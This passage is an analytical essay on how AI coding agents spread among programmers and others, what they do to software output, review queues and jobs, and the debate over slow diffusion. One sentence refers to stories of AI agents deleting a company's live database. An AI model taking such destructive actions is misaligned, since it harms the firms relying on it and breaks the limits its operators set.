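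The best evidence on editors comes from Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) tracked which of the company's software engineers tried Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, between January and April 2026. Engineers who had used Copilot in their editor on more than 60 days of the previous 13 weeks had 83% higher odds of trying the agent than those who hadn't used Copilot in their editor at all. But the editor users were somewhat less likely to keep using the agent, perhaps because they had a familiar tool to go back to.

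Colleagues' use of the agent predicted whether an engineer would try it better than the engineer's own past habits did. Murphy-Hill et al. grouped each engineer with everyone who reported to the same manager's manager. If more than a quarter of that group had used the agent in the past two weeks, the engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as if nobody had. (A 2% chance of trying it in a given week, for example, would become about 6%.) Seniority made only a modest difference, and years at the company made almost none. The study can't show whether engineers copied their colleagues or whether similar people tend to work together. Either way, even among professional software engineers, trying the agent was strongly linked to whether colleagues used it.

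Technical skill doesn't guarantee adoption either. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a software firm, which it calls SoftHouse, that bought commercial AI tools and encouraged its engineers to use them but didn't require it. The firm had hoped for 50% adoption and ended up looking for ways to revive the effort. In Stack Overflow's survey (2024), 66% of people still learning to code used AI tools, compared with 63% of professionals. If skill drove adoption, learners should have used the tools less than professionals. Newer GitHub users also got more of their code from AI than veterans did.

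### Can people without a coding background use a coding agent?

If AI is useful to programmers because of their technical skill, people without that skill should do badly with the same tools. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tests this with about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It covers only interactive sessions, in which a person and the agent take turns.

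Anthropic couldn't ask users whether they got what they wanted, so it had Claude read the transcripts. One classifier decided whether the person had succeeded, partly succeeded, failed, or had no clear goal. Another looked for evidence of success, such as a commit that matched the request, tests that passed, or the user saying that the result worked. A session counted as a "verified success" only if Claude judged it successful and found at least one such piece of evidence. Anthropic left out the roughly 8% of sessions without a clear goal.

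Claude was also able to infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, from clues such as file names, vocabulary and documents. It was told not to treat coding itself as a sign that someone was a programmer, so a lawyer who writes a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts should count as a lawyer.

| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Producing code, by people in software-related jobs | 34% | 89% |
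| Producing code, by people in other jobs | 29% | 88% |
| All kinds, by people rated novices at the task | 15% | 77% |
| All kinds, by people rated intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

The verified rates look low mainly because many sessions leave no hard evidence. They may also favour programmers, who routinely save commits and run tests. On the looser measure, the gap between programmers and everyone else almost disappears. The ten largest occupation groups were all within seven percentage points of the software group on verified success in coding sessions. Managers did slightly better than the software group, though perhaps only because they are more likely to tell the agent when it has done well.

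Knowledge of the task made a much bigger difference than occupation. Claude rated each user's expertise by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to check, and whether they corrected it or it corrected them. This kind of expertise is separate from knowing how to code. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and notices when it mishandles an unusual case at the end of the month. She counts as an expert at that task, while a senior engineer asking her first question about Rust counts as a beginner.

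Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The success and abandonment rates come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value. Most of the benefit came from competence, and deep expertise added only a little more.

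Some of this link may be circular. The same model judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a user may have looked like a novice because the session went badly. I trust the finding about occupations more, but it has problems too. Claude judged success against what each person set out to do, and a lawyer may have set out to do something easier than an engineer would. A programmer employed by a law firm might also be mistaken for a lawyer. Anthropic sells the tool, and it benefits if people believe that anyone can use it.

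The most important problem is that the data only include people who chose to use a coding agent. A lawyer who does so is probably more curious about technology than her colleagues, and probably has a task in mind that suits the tool. The study shows that people like her do nearly as well as programmers, but we can't infer that her colleagues would.

Being "tech-savvy" could affect both who tries an AI tool and how well they use it, but the study bears only on the second. A coding background doesn't seem to help much once someone is using a recent agent. It may still affect who tries one. It certainly did in 2022, when the main product was autocomplete for code, which is useless to someone who isn't writing any. Since then, using the tools has required less and less coding skill. Users do benefit from knowing the job well enough to say what they want and notice mistakes, and accountants know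 their work this well just as programmers do. Management, sales and legal occupations were the fastest-growing groups outside software in Anthropic's data, so some people in other fields have started to try the tools.

### Why AI companies built for programmers first

Programmers also had better tools to adopt, partly because AI companies had several reasons to start with them.

One cause was the supply of training data. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that they had collected code from 54 million public GitHub repositories to train Codex. A version of Codex powered the first Copilot. Accountants and doctors have no public store of their working files on that scale, and confidentiality would usually prevent them from creating one.

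Another was developers' high pay. The median American software developer earned about $133,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared with about $50,000 for all workers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure is about 8% of the median developer's monthly wage and about a fifth of the median worker's. At that price, a tool that saved a tenth of a worker's time would be worth buying for the median developer but not for the median worker. High wages can't be the whole reason, though, since doctors and lawyers earn even more.

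AI companies also employ thousands of programmers, who can test a coding tool before anyone else buys it. Sumner had this kind of early access at Anthropic when he translated Bun. Microsoft's engineers had access to Copilot CLI through a preview programme before GitHub made it generally available in February 2026. That spring, Microsoft announced internally that most of them would lose their Claude Code licences and should switch to its own product. Robbes and colleagues found that Microsoft was the earliest and largest adopter of agents among the organisations they studied on GitHub, with traces of agent use in 619 projects. They point out that a company that sells agents has an incentive to set an example.

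Narayanan and Kapoor argue that products improve slowly because they need real use. A company that builds a tool for hospitals has to find a hospital willing to try it, negotiate access and wait for feedback. But people who build coding agents can use them all day and fix what annoys them, which probably removed much of the usual delay.

Finally, AI companies want to automate their own research, much of which is writing and running code, so they would want good coding agents even if they never sold them. In October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

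It is hard to weigh these reasons against checkable output, because all of them would lead us to expect coding tools to come first and improve quickly. They explain less about why people adopted the tools. SoftHouse also had access to commercial AI tools, but its engineers' adoption of them still disappointed the company.

### Employers who count tokens

Some programmers use AI because their employers insist. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told all its staff that using AI well was a basic expectation of the job. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. Both examples appear in He et al. Some employers now require staff to use a set number of tokens or log a certain amount of time on AI platforms, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

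In the first half of 2026, this pressure produced "tokenmaxxing", the practice of using as many tokens as possible for its own sake. An engineer at Meta had built a leaderboard that ranked employees by the tokens they used. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, wrote that developers at Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and other large companies were deliberately burning tokens to meet usage metrics. LeadDev reported that Amazon, OpenAI and others also set up formal or informal leaderboards. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a report that Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost Meta over $1.4 million.

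The craze for using as much AI as possible lasted a few months. In May, Fortune (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Amazon employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb its leaderboard. Amazon scrapped the leaderboard later that month (The News International, *AI is reshaping software engineering, here's what developers say*, 2026). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, reportedly asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", and Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in about four months, according to Fortune. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by mid-June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping how much AI their employees could use.

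DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, argues that leaderboards give hesitant developers a fairly low-stakes reason to experiment, and that a team can't benefit from AI until its members have tried it. But DORA doesn't recommend leaderboards as a lasting measure, and only 19% of respondents to LeadDev's survey called tokenmaxxing effective.

The pressure continued after the leaderboards disappeared. Adaptavist, a technology consultancy, surveyed 1,000 developers in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands in 2026. Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, gives the main results:

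- 52% used AI more often than necessary to meet their organisation's expectations.
- 47% said their employer judged them on how much they used AI rather than on the quality of their work.
- 58% said AI use was becoming a formal performance metric.
- 37% worried that they could lose their job if they didn't use AI.

The 52% figure doesn't support the suggestion, at the start of Sugue's article, that half of developers use AI "mainly" to show management that they are adopting it. Someone can use AI more than she needs to and still find most of it useful. *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology* (Woollacott, November 2026) added that three in ten of Adaptavist's respondents thought AI was already harming their career progression. There is also evidence of enthusiasm. *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI* (Hale, December 2026) reported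 that many developers would choose unlimited AI access over a 10% raise.

### How much does pressure inflate the figures?

Developers' answers show that padding is common, but not how much of their use is padding. The best measurement comes from outside software. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 office and sales staff an internal AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for a first failure and a 200-yuan fine for repeated ones.

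Another 31.2% of employees first used the assistant in April, and 9.1% in May, so the share who had ever used it rose from about 15% to 55% in two months. A survey of whether these employees used AI at work would have shown extremely rapid adoption.

The researchers could also read the queries, and 31% were exact repeats or unrelated to work. Of the employees who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Use surged towards the end of each month. When the company lowered the target to 100, some branches switched months before others, so Gong and colleagues could compare them. The lower target cut the average employee's use by 29 queries a month, or about 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop, and the number of useful queries did not clearly change. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%, perhaps because salespeople had more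 time to sell.

Pressure to use AI affects some adoption figures more than others. A threat of dismissal raises the share of users by making people use AI who otherwise wouldn't. When people who already use AI pad their usage, that share doesn't change, but counts of tokens, hours and days of use are inflated. Software's lead is largest on these counts.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that the 52% of developers who overuse AI pad their use as much as the medical-device staff did, so that 31% of it is worthless, and that all developers use AI equally. Then about 16% of developers' AI use is padding. Removing that share from computing's AI-assisted work hours for the second quarter of 2026 would reduce its lead over business and finance from 1.8 times to 1.5 times. The true correction could be smaller, since employers in other fields also set targets, or larger, since that quarter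 included the height of tokenmaxxing. Leaderboards may also have caused some of the jump in computing's AI-assisted hours in the first half of 2026, alongside better agents.

A target doesn't always lead to padding. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Developers could easily have cheated by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Output barely changed at the time of the announcement and rose mainly after individual developers started using AI. Developers may have had less reason to waste tokens because the target was for finished changes rather than AI use. The announcement set off a wave of adoption, but 113 of the 564 developers in the main sample never used either of the company's two main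 AI tools, although some of them may have left before the target existed.

Employer pressure also came too late to explain how adoption began. AI-written code was already common on GitHub by the end of 2024, often in projects where no manager was tracking its use. Shopify's memo and the target to double output both date from 2025, and the leaderboards from 2026. By the time most of these employers began pushing AI tools, many of their programmers had already chosen to use them.

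## Has fast adoption led to more finished software?

AI tools have produced much more code and probably a modest increase in finished software. The size of the gap depends on which stage of the workflow one measures. In the postcode example, the agent finishes when the tests pass and the team finishes when a colleague merges the change, but the customer sees no difference until the next release.

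### Eight times the code, a fifth more releases

To measure the gap, Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with confidential Microsoft data on who used Copilot and when. They followed more than 100,000 developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 or an agent in 2025, and paired each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They didn't use developers from the same year because, by 2025, those with no public trace of AI may have been using it privately, which would have hidden part of the effect. Each developer from the earlier year also had to have opened a pull request on the matching date. People tend to take up new tools when they are busy, and without this condition the comparison would have counted that extra activity as an effect of the tool.

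The table gives the average change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over. "Projects" are the different repositories a developer worked on in a week.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
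| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No estimate | +30% |

The last column shows Demirer and colleagues' headline result, in which commits rise by about 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30% with all three generations of tools. These figures are sums of separate estimates, since the study did not follow the same developers from no AI to autocomplete and then to agents.

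The 741% rise is for interactive agents alone, and the matching rise in releases is 20%. The 30% figure also includes autocomplete's 10%. Autonomous agents have no separate figure for releases because they can't publish one. But the people who used them are also in the sample for interactive agents, so any help autonomous agents gave with releases is probably already included in the 20%.

The percentages overstate the change in total output, because each developer counts equally. Someone who goes from one commit a week to two raises the average more than a professional who goes from 20 to 30. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier activity gives a rise of roughly 70% in total commits, compared with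 109% in the table.

The release figures cover a much smaller group. Demirer and colleagues couldn't calculate a percentage change from zero, so they dropped everyone who had made no release in the 11 weeks before adoption, which was most of the sample. This excludes developers who published their first program with an agent's help. Among those who remained, releases rose by 29% for people who adopted Claude Code but by only 0.2% for those who adopted Codex, although the Codex users changed almost nine times as many lines as before. Claude Code's users may have been more skilled to begin with.

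A count of releases also doesn't measure how much changed in each one. A team that publishes every second Tuesday may put more into each version without publishing more often. Sumner's rewrite of Bun replaced half a million lines of code, and it could have gone out as a single release.

To check whether busy developers could have produced these results without AI, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two coding products that contain no AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a tool for packaging programs so that they run anywhere, was associated with a lasting rise of about 23%, some of which Docker may have caused. Even if all of it were bias, most of the 109% rise for interactive agents would remain. Two of the three researchers disclose that they are paid research consultants for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but Copilot's interactive agent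 did worse than Claude Code in their results.

### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of bottlenecks. At each stage of the workflow, a team combines the previous stage's output with new effort. For example, people have to review pull requests and decide whether a version is ready for customers. A large increase in code helps only to the extent that code can substitute for that effort.

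The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. When σ is very high, one can easily replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.25, which is fairly close to zero, so neither input can easily replace the other.

Suppose the input from the stage before grows by a factor A while human effort stays the same. The output of the next stage then grows by a factor

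G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

The weight θ is the share of a small increase in incoming work that passes through to output. If θ is 0.5, the first 1% of extra code raises output by about 0.5%. When σ is 0.25, ρ is −3.

In a single stage with equal weights, finished changes depend on AI-written code and human review, and θ is 0.5. If the AI writes twice as much code, A is 2, and 2 to the power of −3 is 1/8. The sum in the brackets is then 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5, or 0.5625. Raising that to the power of −1/3 gives 1.21, so doubling the AI's output raises the total by 21%.

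If the AI's output grows without limit, A^−3 shrinks to zero, leaving only 0.5 in the brackets. The result is 1.26, so unlimited code raises the total by only 26%, and most of that gain comes from the first doubling. If the reviewers' output had doubled along with the AI's, the total would have doubled.

The weights in real software work are probably not equal. Demirer and colleagues chose values for θ and σ that best reproduced the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines, and got a θ of about 0.75. Applying the formula five times, once for each stage after the first, gives these predictions:

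| Stage | Predicted rise with autocomplete | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | (starting point) | 228% |
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

With these values, even an infinite supply of code would raise releases by only about 9.4%, compared with 9.1% for the code autocomplete actually added. If AI could only write code, making it better at that would therefore add almost nothing more to releases.

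Interactive agents exceeded this limit, with 20% more releases. In the model, this is possible only if they also help with later stages, for instance by organising changes across files and preparing pull requests. The limit therefore depends on how work is divided between people and AI, and it rises whenever AI takes over another stage.

The model fits well, but it uses two adjustable values to match only five numbers. It also assumes that every stage works alike and that people don't move their time from typing to reviewing, although they can. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and treat the 0.25 as suggestive. The measured drop from lines of code to releases doesn't depend on the model.

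### More apps, but no more use of them

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in four app marketplaces. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. New apps on Google Play fell for a long period to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

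Total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the downloads each month's new apps received in their first three months, using ratings for Apple because it doesn't publish downloads. The totals were flat or falling in all three stores where they could measure them. Meanwhile, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

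They conclude that the extra apps have brought consumers little benefit, even from niche apps that suit a few people very well. That may go too far. If the share of apps with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14% while the total number of apps doubles, the number of such apps still rises by a third. An app that a teacher writes for her own class would also count as a failure by this measure, however useful it is. But the evidence rules out a wave of new hits, at least through early 2026.

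Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or whether nobody finds them. People have limited time for apps, and an app store can show only a few at the top of its search results. If nobody finds the new apps, the bottleneck is customers' attention, which no coding tool can increase.

### Inside companies, changes wait for review

App stores and public repositories leave out most professional programming. Chen and Stratton study it with data from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows employers what their engineering teams are doing. They compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Their data cover the work from the first line of code to the closing of an "issue" in Jira, a task-tracking program. A Jira issue normally closes once the change is running in the real product, so closed issues are a reasonable measure of finished work.

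In the August 2026 version of their study, which covers 718 firms, Chen and Stratton found that coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Completed issues did not rise significantly, and they could rule out a gain of more than 12%. Autocomplete and chat assistants had smaller effects at every stage.

A revision dated November 14 is more favourable to AI. Woodruff (2026) summarises it in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, and *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode from Software Architektur im Stream, describes the same sample of 720,542 developers.

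| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Completed Jira issues | Not significant; at most +12% | +14%, borderline |

The new estimate for completed work is above the ceiling that Chen and Stratton set three months earlier. The extra data come from a period when agents were spreading and improving quickly, which would explain the change. The set of firms also changed, so the two columns are not a clean before-and-after comparison. The first version, from January, covered about 500 companies and showed no significant rise in features shipped, according to Jellyfish. Agents have probably begun to increase finished work inside firms, but the evidence is one borderline estimate.

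Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an issue would take an engineer, and the average predicted time did not change after firms adopted AI. This is evidence against the objection that developers with AI take on bigger tasks, so that each completed issue represents more work than before.

The extra code mostly ends up waiting for review. Woodruff reports that the time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56%. Changes waited about 60% longer for a reviewer, reviews took 59% longer, and reviewers left 39% more comments on each change. Firms responded by moving people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour spent on coding fell by 23% while the labour spent on review rose by 43%. Bug reports did not increase significantly.

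Woodruff had argued two days earlier that teams usually cope by approving changes without reading them, but he retracted this after seeing the paper. It does happen in places, though. At the company that aimed to double its pull requests, He and colleagues found that each reviewer handled about twice as many as before. Automated tools soon reviewed more changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Firms that pay Jellyfish to analyse their engineering may be more careful than most.

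AI review is the obvious remedy, but it hasn't clearly worked yet. According to Woodruff, 79% of firms in the revised study had AI review tools, and people still did most of the reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up. Perhaps the teams with the longest review queues were the most likely to try it, which would hide some of the benefit.

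Hiring more reviewers is also difficult. In 83% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, which a newcomer would need time to learn. Chen and Stratton simulate, rather than forecast, how review speed could affect software output by 2031. If review continues at its present speed, output rises by 58% and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341%.

### Why one study's effects are so much larger

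Agents raised lines of code by 741% in one study and by 30–44% in the other. Much of this difference comes from the studies' starting points. Demirer and colleagues measure from when an individual first uses a tool, while Chen and Stratton measure from when the firm adopts one. In a post about their earlier work for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton define the adoption date as the day a firm begins using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor.

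When a firm's licence arrives, some of its engineers may not touch the tool, and others may have been using it through a personal account for months. Suppose the tool doubles an engineer's output from one unit to two. If 50 of a firm's 100 engineers already use it privately, 30 start when the licence arrives and 20 never do, the firm's output rises from 150 units to 180. The measured effect is 20%, although the tool has doubled every user's output. Chen and Stratton say that uneven use within firms probably explains why their estimates are on the low side.

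The studies also cover different people. Many of the developers in Demirer and colleagues' study write open-source code in their spare time, and the most casual of them gained the most in percentage terms. Employees often work on old, complicated programs, and a company study by He and colleagues found that the gains were mostly in newer repositories, with almost none in the oldest. Chen and Stratton's estimates are therefore a better guide to what a firm gets from buying the tools, while Demirer and colleagues' estimates better show what changes for someone who chooses to use them.

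The two estimates are surprisingly close on how much finished work increased relative to pull requests. Among users of interactive agents, pull requests rose by 65% and releases by 20%, or about 31% as much. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, pull requests rose by 36% and completed issues by 14%, or about 38% as much. The match may be partly luck, because releases and issues are different things and the 14% is uncertain.

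### A randomised trial that became hard to repeat

Neither study assigned AI use at random, but a METR trial in early 2025 did. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with the Claude models of the time.

In one trial, tasks took developers 19% longer with AI, yet they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The trial became the best-known evidence against AI coding tools, and it does show that developers' own estimates of time saved can be badly wrong. But it covered only a few people working on mature projects, where experts need the least help, and the tools came before most of today's agents, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

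METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. METR estimated that developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% faster to 9% slower. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR considered even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. These were presumably the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

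The developers' reluctance is good evidence of how much their habits had changed in a year. It doesn't prove that AI was saving them as much time as they thought, since the first group had also been confident but was wrong. This kind of trial also measures only how quickly one person completes a task, so even a perfect one couldn't show how much software a team ships.

### Employment

Programmers have kept their jobs so far, although their number is growing more slowly. In their August version, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, but could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in its engineers. In *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve paper, Crane and Soto (2026) found that employment in programming-heavy occupations in the US has kept growing since ChatGPT's release,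 but much more slowly, and that a slump in the industries that employ programmers doesn't explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the estimated slowdown as about three percentage points a year compared with a world without AI, and point out that the method misses people who became self-employed. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, reports a record number of software developer jobs, which is compatible with slower growth.

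### Internal software and newer models

Most companies write software they never sell, such as a warehouse's stock system or a bank's fraud checks. Demirer and colleagues' data exclude this software unless the code is public. Chen and Stratton's data include some of it, but a completed issue counts the same whether it saves the company a million dollars or changes the colour of a button. Neither paper measures what the finished software is worth, and any evidence they have of its quality is indirect.

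These studies also don't count most software written by people who aren't programmers. An accountant who has an agent write a one-off script to reconcile two spreadsheets doesn't open a pull request, publish a release or close a Jira issue. If AI leads to many small programs like this, the studies will miss a real increase in useful software.

The tools have also changed since most of the data were collected. The last adopters in Demirer and colleagues' study started in December 2025, and its records of their work on GitHub end in March 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Most of the paper's researchers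 work at OpenAI.

Whether newer models will raise the figures depends partly on what has driven the gains so far. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code's effect on commits among its first adopters was steady for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. They conclude that better models mattered more than practice. By contrast, a study by He and colleagues at their own company found that a developer's pull requests rose by about 12% when she started using AI and doubled only after about nine months of use. It found no distinguishable difference between three generations of models. But models improved during those same months, so the effects of practice and better models are hard to tell apart.

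If better models only write more code, reviewers will fall further behind. More of the gain will reach customers if the code needs less checking or if teams come to trust an AI's review of it. In the meantime, Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and move the people this frees to merging, releasing and maintaining software, as Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*.

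## Does the software case count for or against slow diffusion?

People on both sides of the argument about slow diffusion cite software as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are still the bottleneck in software even though the field has few obstacles to AI, so they expect most other fields to change more slowly. Their critics argue that programmers took up AI almost as soon as it was good enough. The two sides are partly looking at different stages, since programmers adopted AI within about three years but the output of finished software has grown only modestly.

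### Deciding, executing and delivering

In their June 2026 essay on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, Narayanan and Kapoor divide knowledge work into three layers. Deciding means framing the problem, specifying what to build and planning it. Executing means designing and writing it. Delivering means testing, integrating and maintaining it, and being accountable for the result. People move back and forth between the layers rather than finishing one before starting the next. In the postcode example, someone decides that the complaint is worth acting on, an agent writes the fix, and someone is responsible if the fix stops customers from placing orders.

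On this account, AI has compressed the middle layer and left the other two largely unchanged. The main evidence is Demirer and colleagues' finding that the amount of code rose far more than the number of releases.

The essay also cites a 2019 paper that found developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if a share *s* of a job takes no time, the whole job can go at most 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as fast. Instant coding would therefore make a developer about 1.1 times as fast if coding took 9% of her time, and about 2.6 times as fast if it took 61%.

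Suppose coding took 61 hours of a 100-hour job and AI has already cut that to 6. The job now takes 45 hours, and a perfect coding model could save only the 6 still spent on coding. Halving the other 39 hours would save more than three times as much. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect little further change from models that only get better at executing.

They then extend the argument to other fields, which they expect to be even safer from mass layoffs because most have more regulation.

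### Will the other two layers resist better models?

The argument depends most on the assumption that deciding and delivering will stay slow as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that AI will take over more and more decisions. But they argue that once every firm can delegate a decision to AI, making it well gives none of them an advantage, and people move on to harder decisions. Because software keeps getting more complex, they see no limit to this shift. They cite Fred Brooks, who argued 40 years ago in *No Silver Bullet* that better tools remove only the accidental difficulties of programming, such as clumsy languages, and not the essential difficulty of specifying what the program should do.

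This is a good reason to think there will always be decisions to make, but a weaker reason to think people will be the best at making them. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) knows of no reason why AI could not learn any given human task, including managing other AIs. A company could pay to record people doing the task, then train a model on the recordings.

Chess is a discouraging precedent for teams of people and AI. After losing to a computer in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one person and one machine, which he argued would beat the machine alone. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, says the human became useless around 2013. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that people add little in chess, but attributed this to the machine's speed and thought few real-world tasks were similar. Figures on the adoption of coding tools can't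 settle whether people will remain useful in those tasks, because that depends on what future models will be able to do.

In software, the outer layers have changed a little. Interactive agents raised releases by more than a tool that only writes code could in Demirer and colleagues' model, so they must have helped with later steps too. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI has left the outer layers largely unchanged is still roughly right, but it was probably more accurate when AI coding tools mainly offered autocomplete.

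For delivering, they argue first that AI is so unreliable that shipping critical code without fully testing and understanding it would endanger a company and its customers. Second, even if that changed, societies could choose to keep people accountable through law and shared norms. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the lifting.

The second reason is as much a recommendation as a forecast. Newman concluded in *Lab vs. Life* that the original essay mostly amounts to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to depart from the pattern of past technologies, and the choice is to keep people in charge even when it is tempting not to. Some firms may choose differently. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

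Narayanan and Kapoor consider such carelessness unusual in high-stakes work. They think stories of agents deleting a company's live database go viral because they are shocking, and that other developers learn from them to be careful. But they also call the lack of data on poorly supervised AI one of the most critical knowledge gaps, so their claim that carelessness is rare is a judgment.

Accountability also doesn't have to take much time. The head of a large engineering department can be accountable for code she has never read because she trusts the people and procedures that checked it. If companies came to trust AI reviewers in the same way, someone would still be accountable, but review would cause much less delay.

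### What missing layoffs can show

Much of the June essay is about jobs. When Block, a payments company, announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, its founder credited AI. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure, and a data scientist there reported very limited productivity gains. Snap also cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs, after an activist investor had demanded savings. In New York State, companies that announce mass layoffs must say whether automation was a cause. By late May, only Nespresso had said it was, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, though other companies may have under-reported.

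These cases are good evidence that executives exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. They are weaker evidence that human bottlenecks remain, because Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people buy much more software when it gets cheaper. If so, companies might keep all their engineers even if each became several times as productive.

Growing demand may protect programmers more than regulation protects workers in some other fields, so even if programmers keep their jobs, workers in those fields may not. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast software with farming, where machines eliminated most of the jobs because people can eat only so much. A profession whose customers want a fairly fixed amount of its work could lose more jobs than software even if it is more heavily regulated.

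### Do the fastest adopters set the pace?

Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research and soon surpasses human ability. He and his colleagues wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay. They argue that the essay looks at the most cautious users, such as courts and hospitals, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads.

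They contrast two ways for AI to reach a hospital. To install a sepsis alarm, the medical director must hold meetings, pay a vendor millions of dollars, hire experts to connect the alarm to the hospital's systems and send doctors for training. A doctor who wants a chatbot to look over a treatment plan just opens one. Alexander, who is a doctor, reports that he and many colleagues do this. AI is general enough to fit into almost any job, so people bring it to work themselves, often against company policy.

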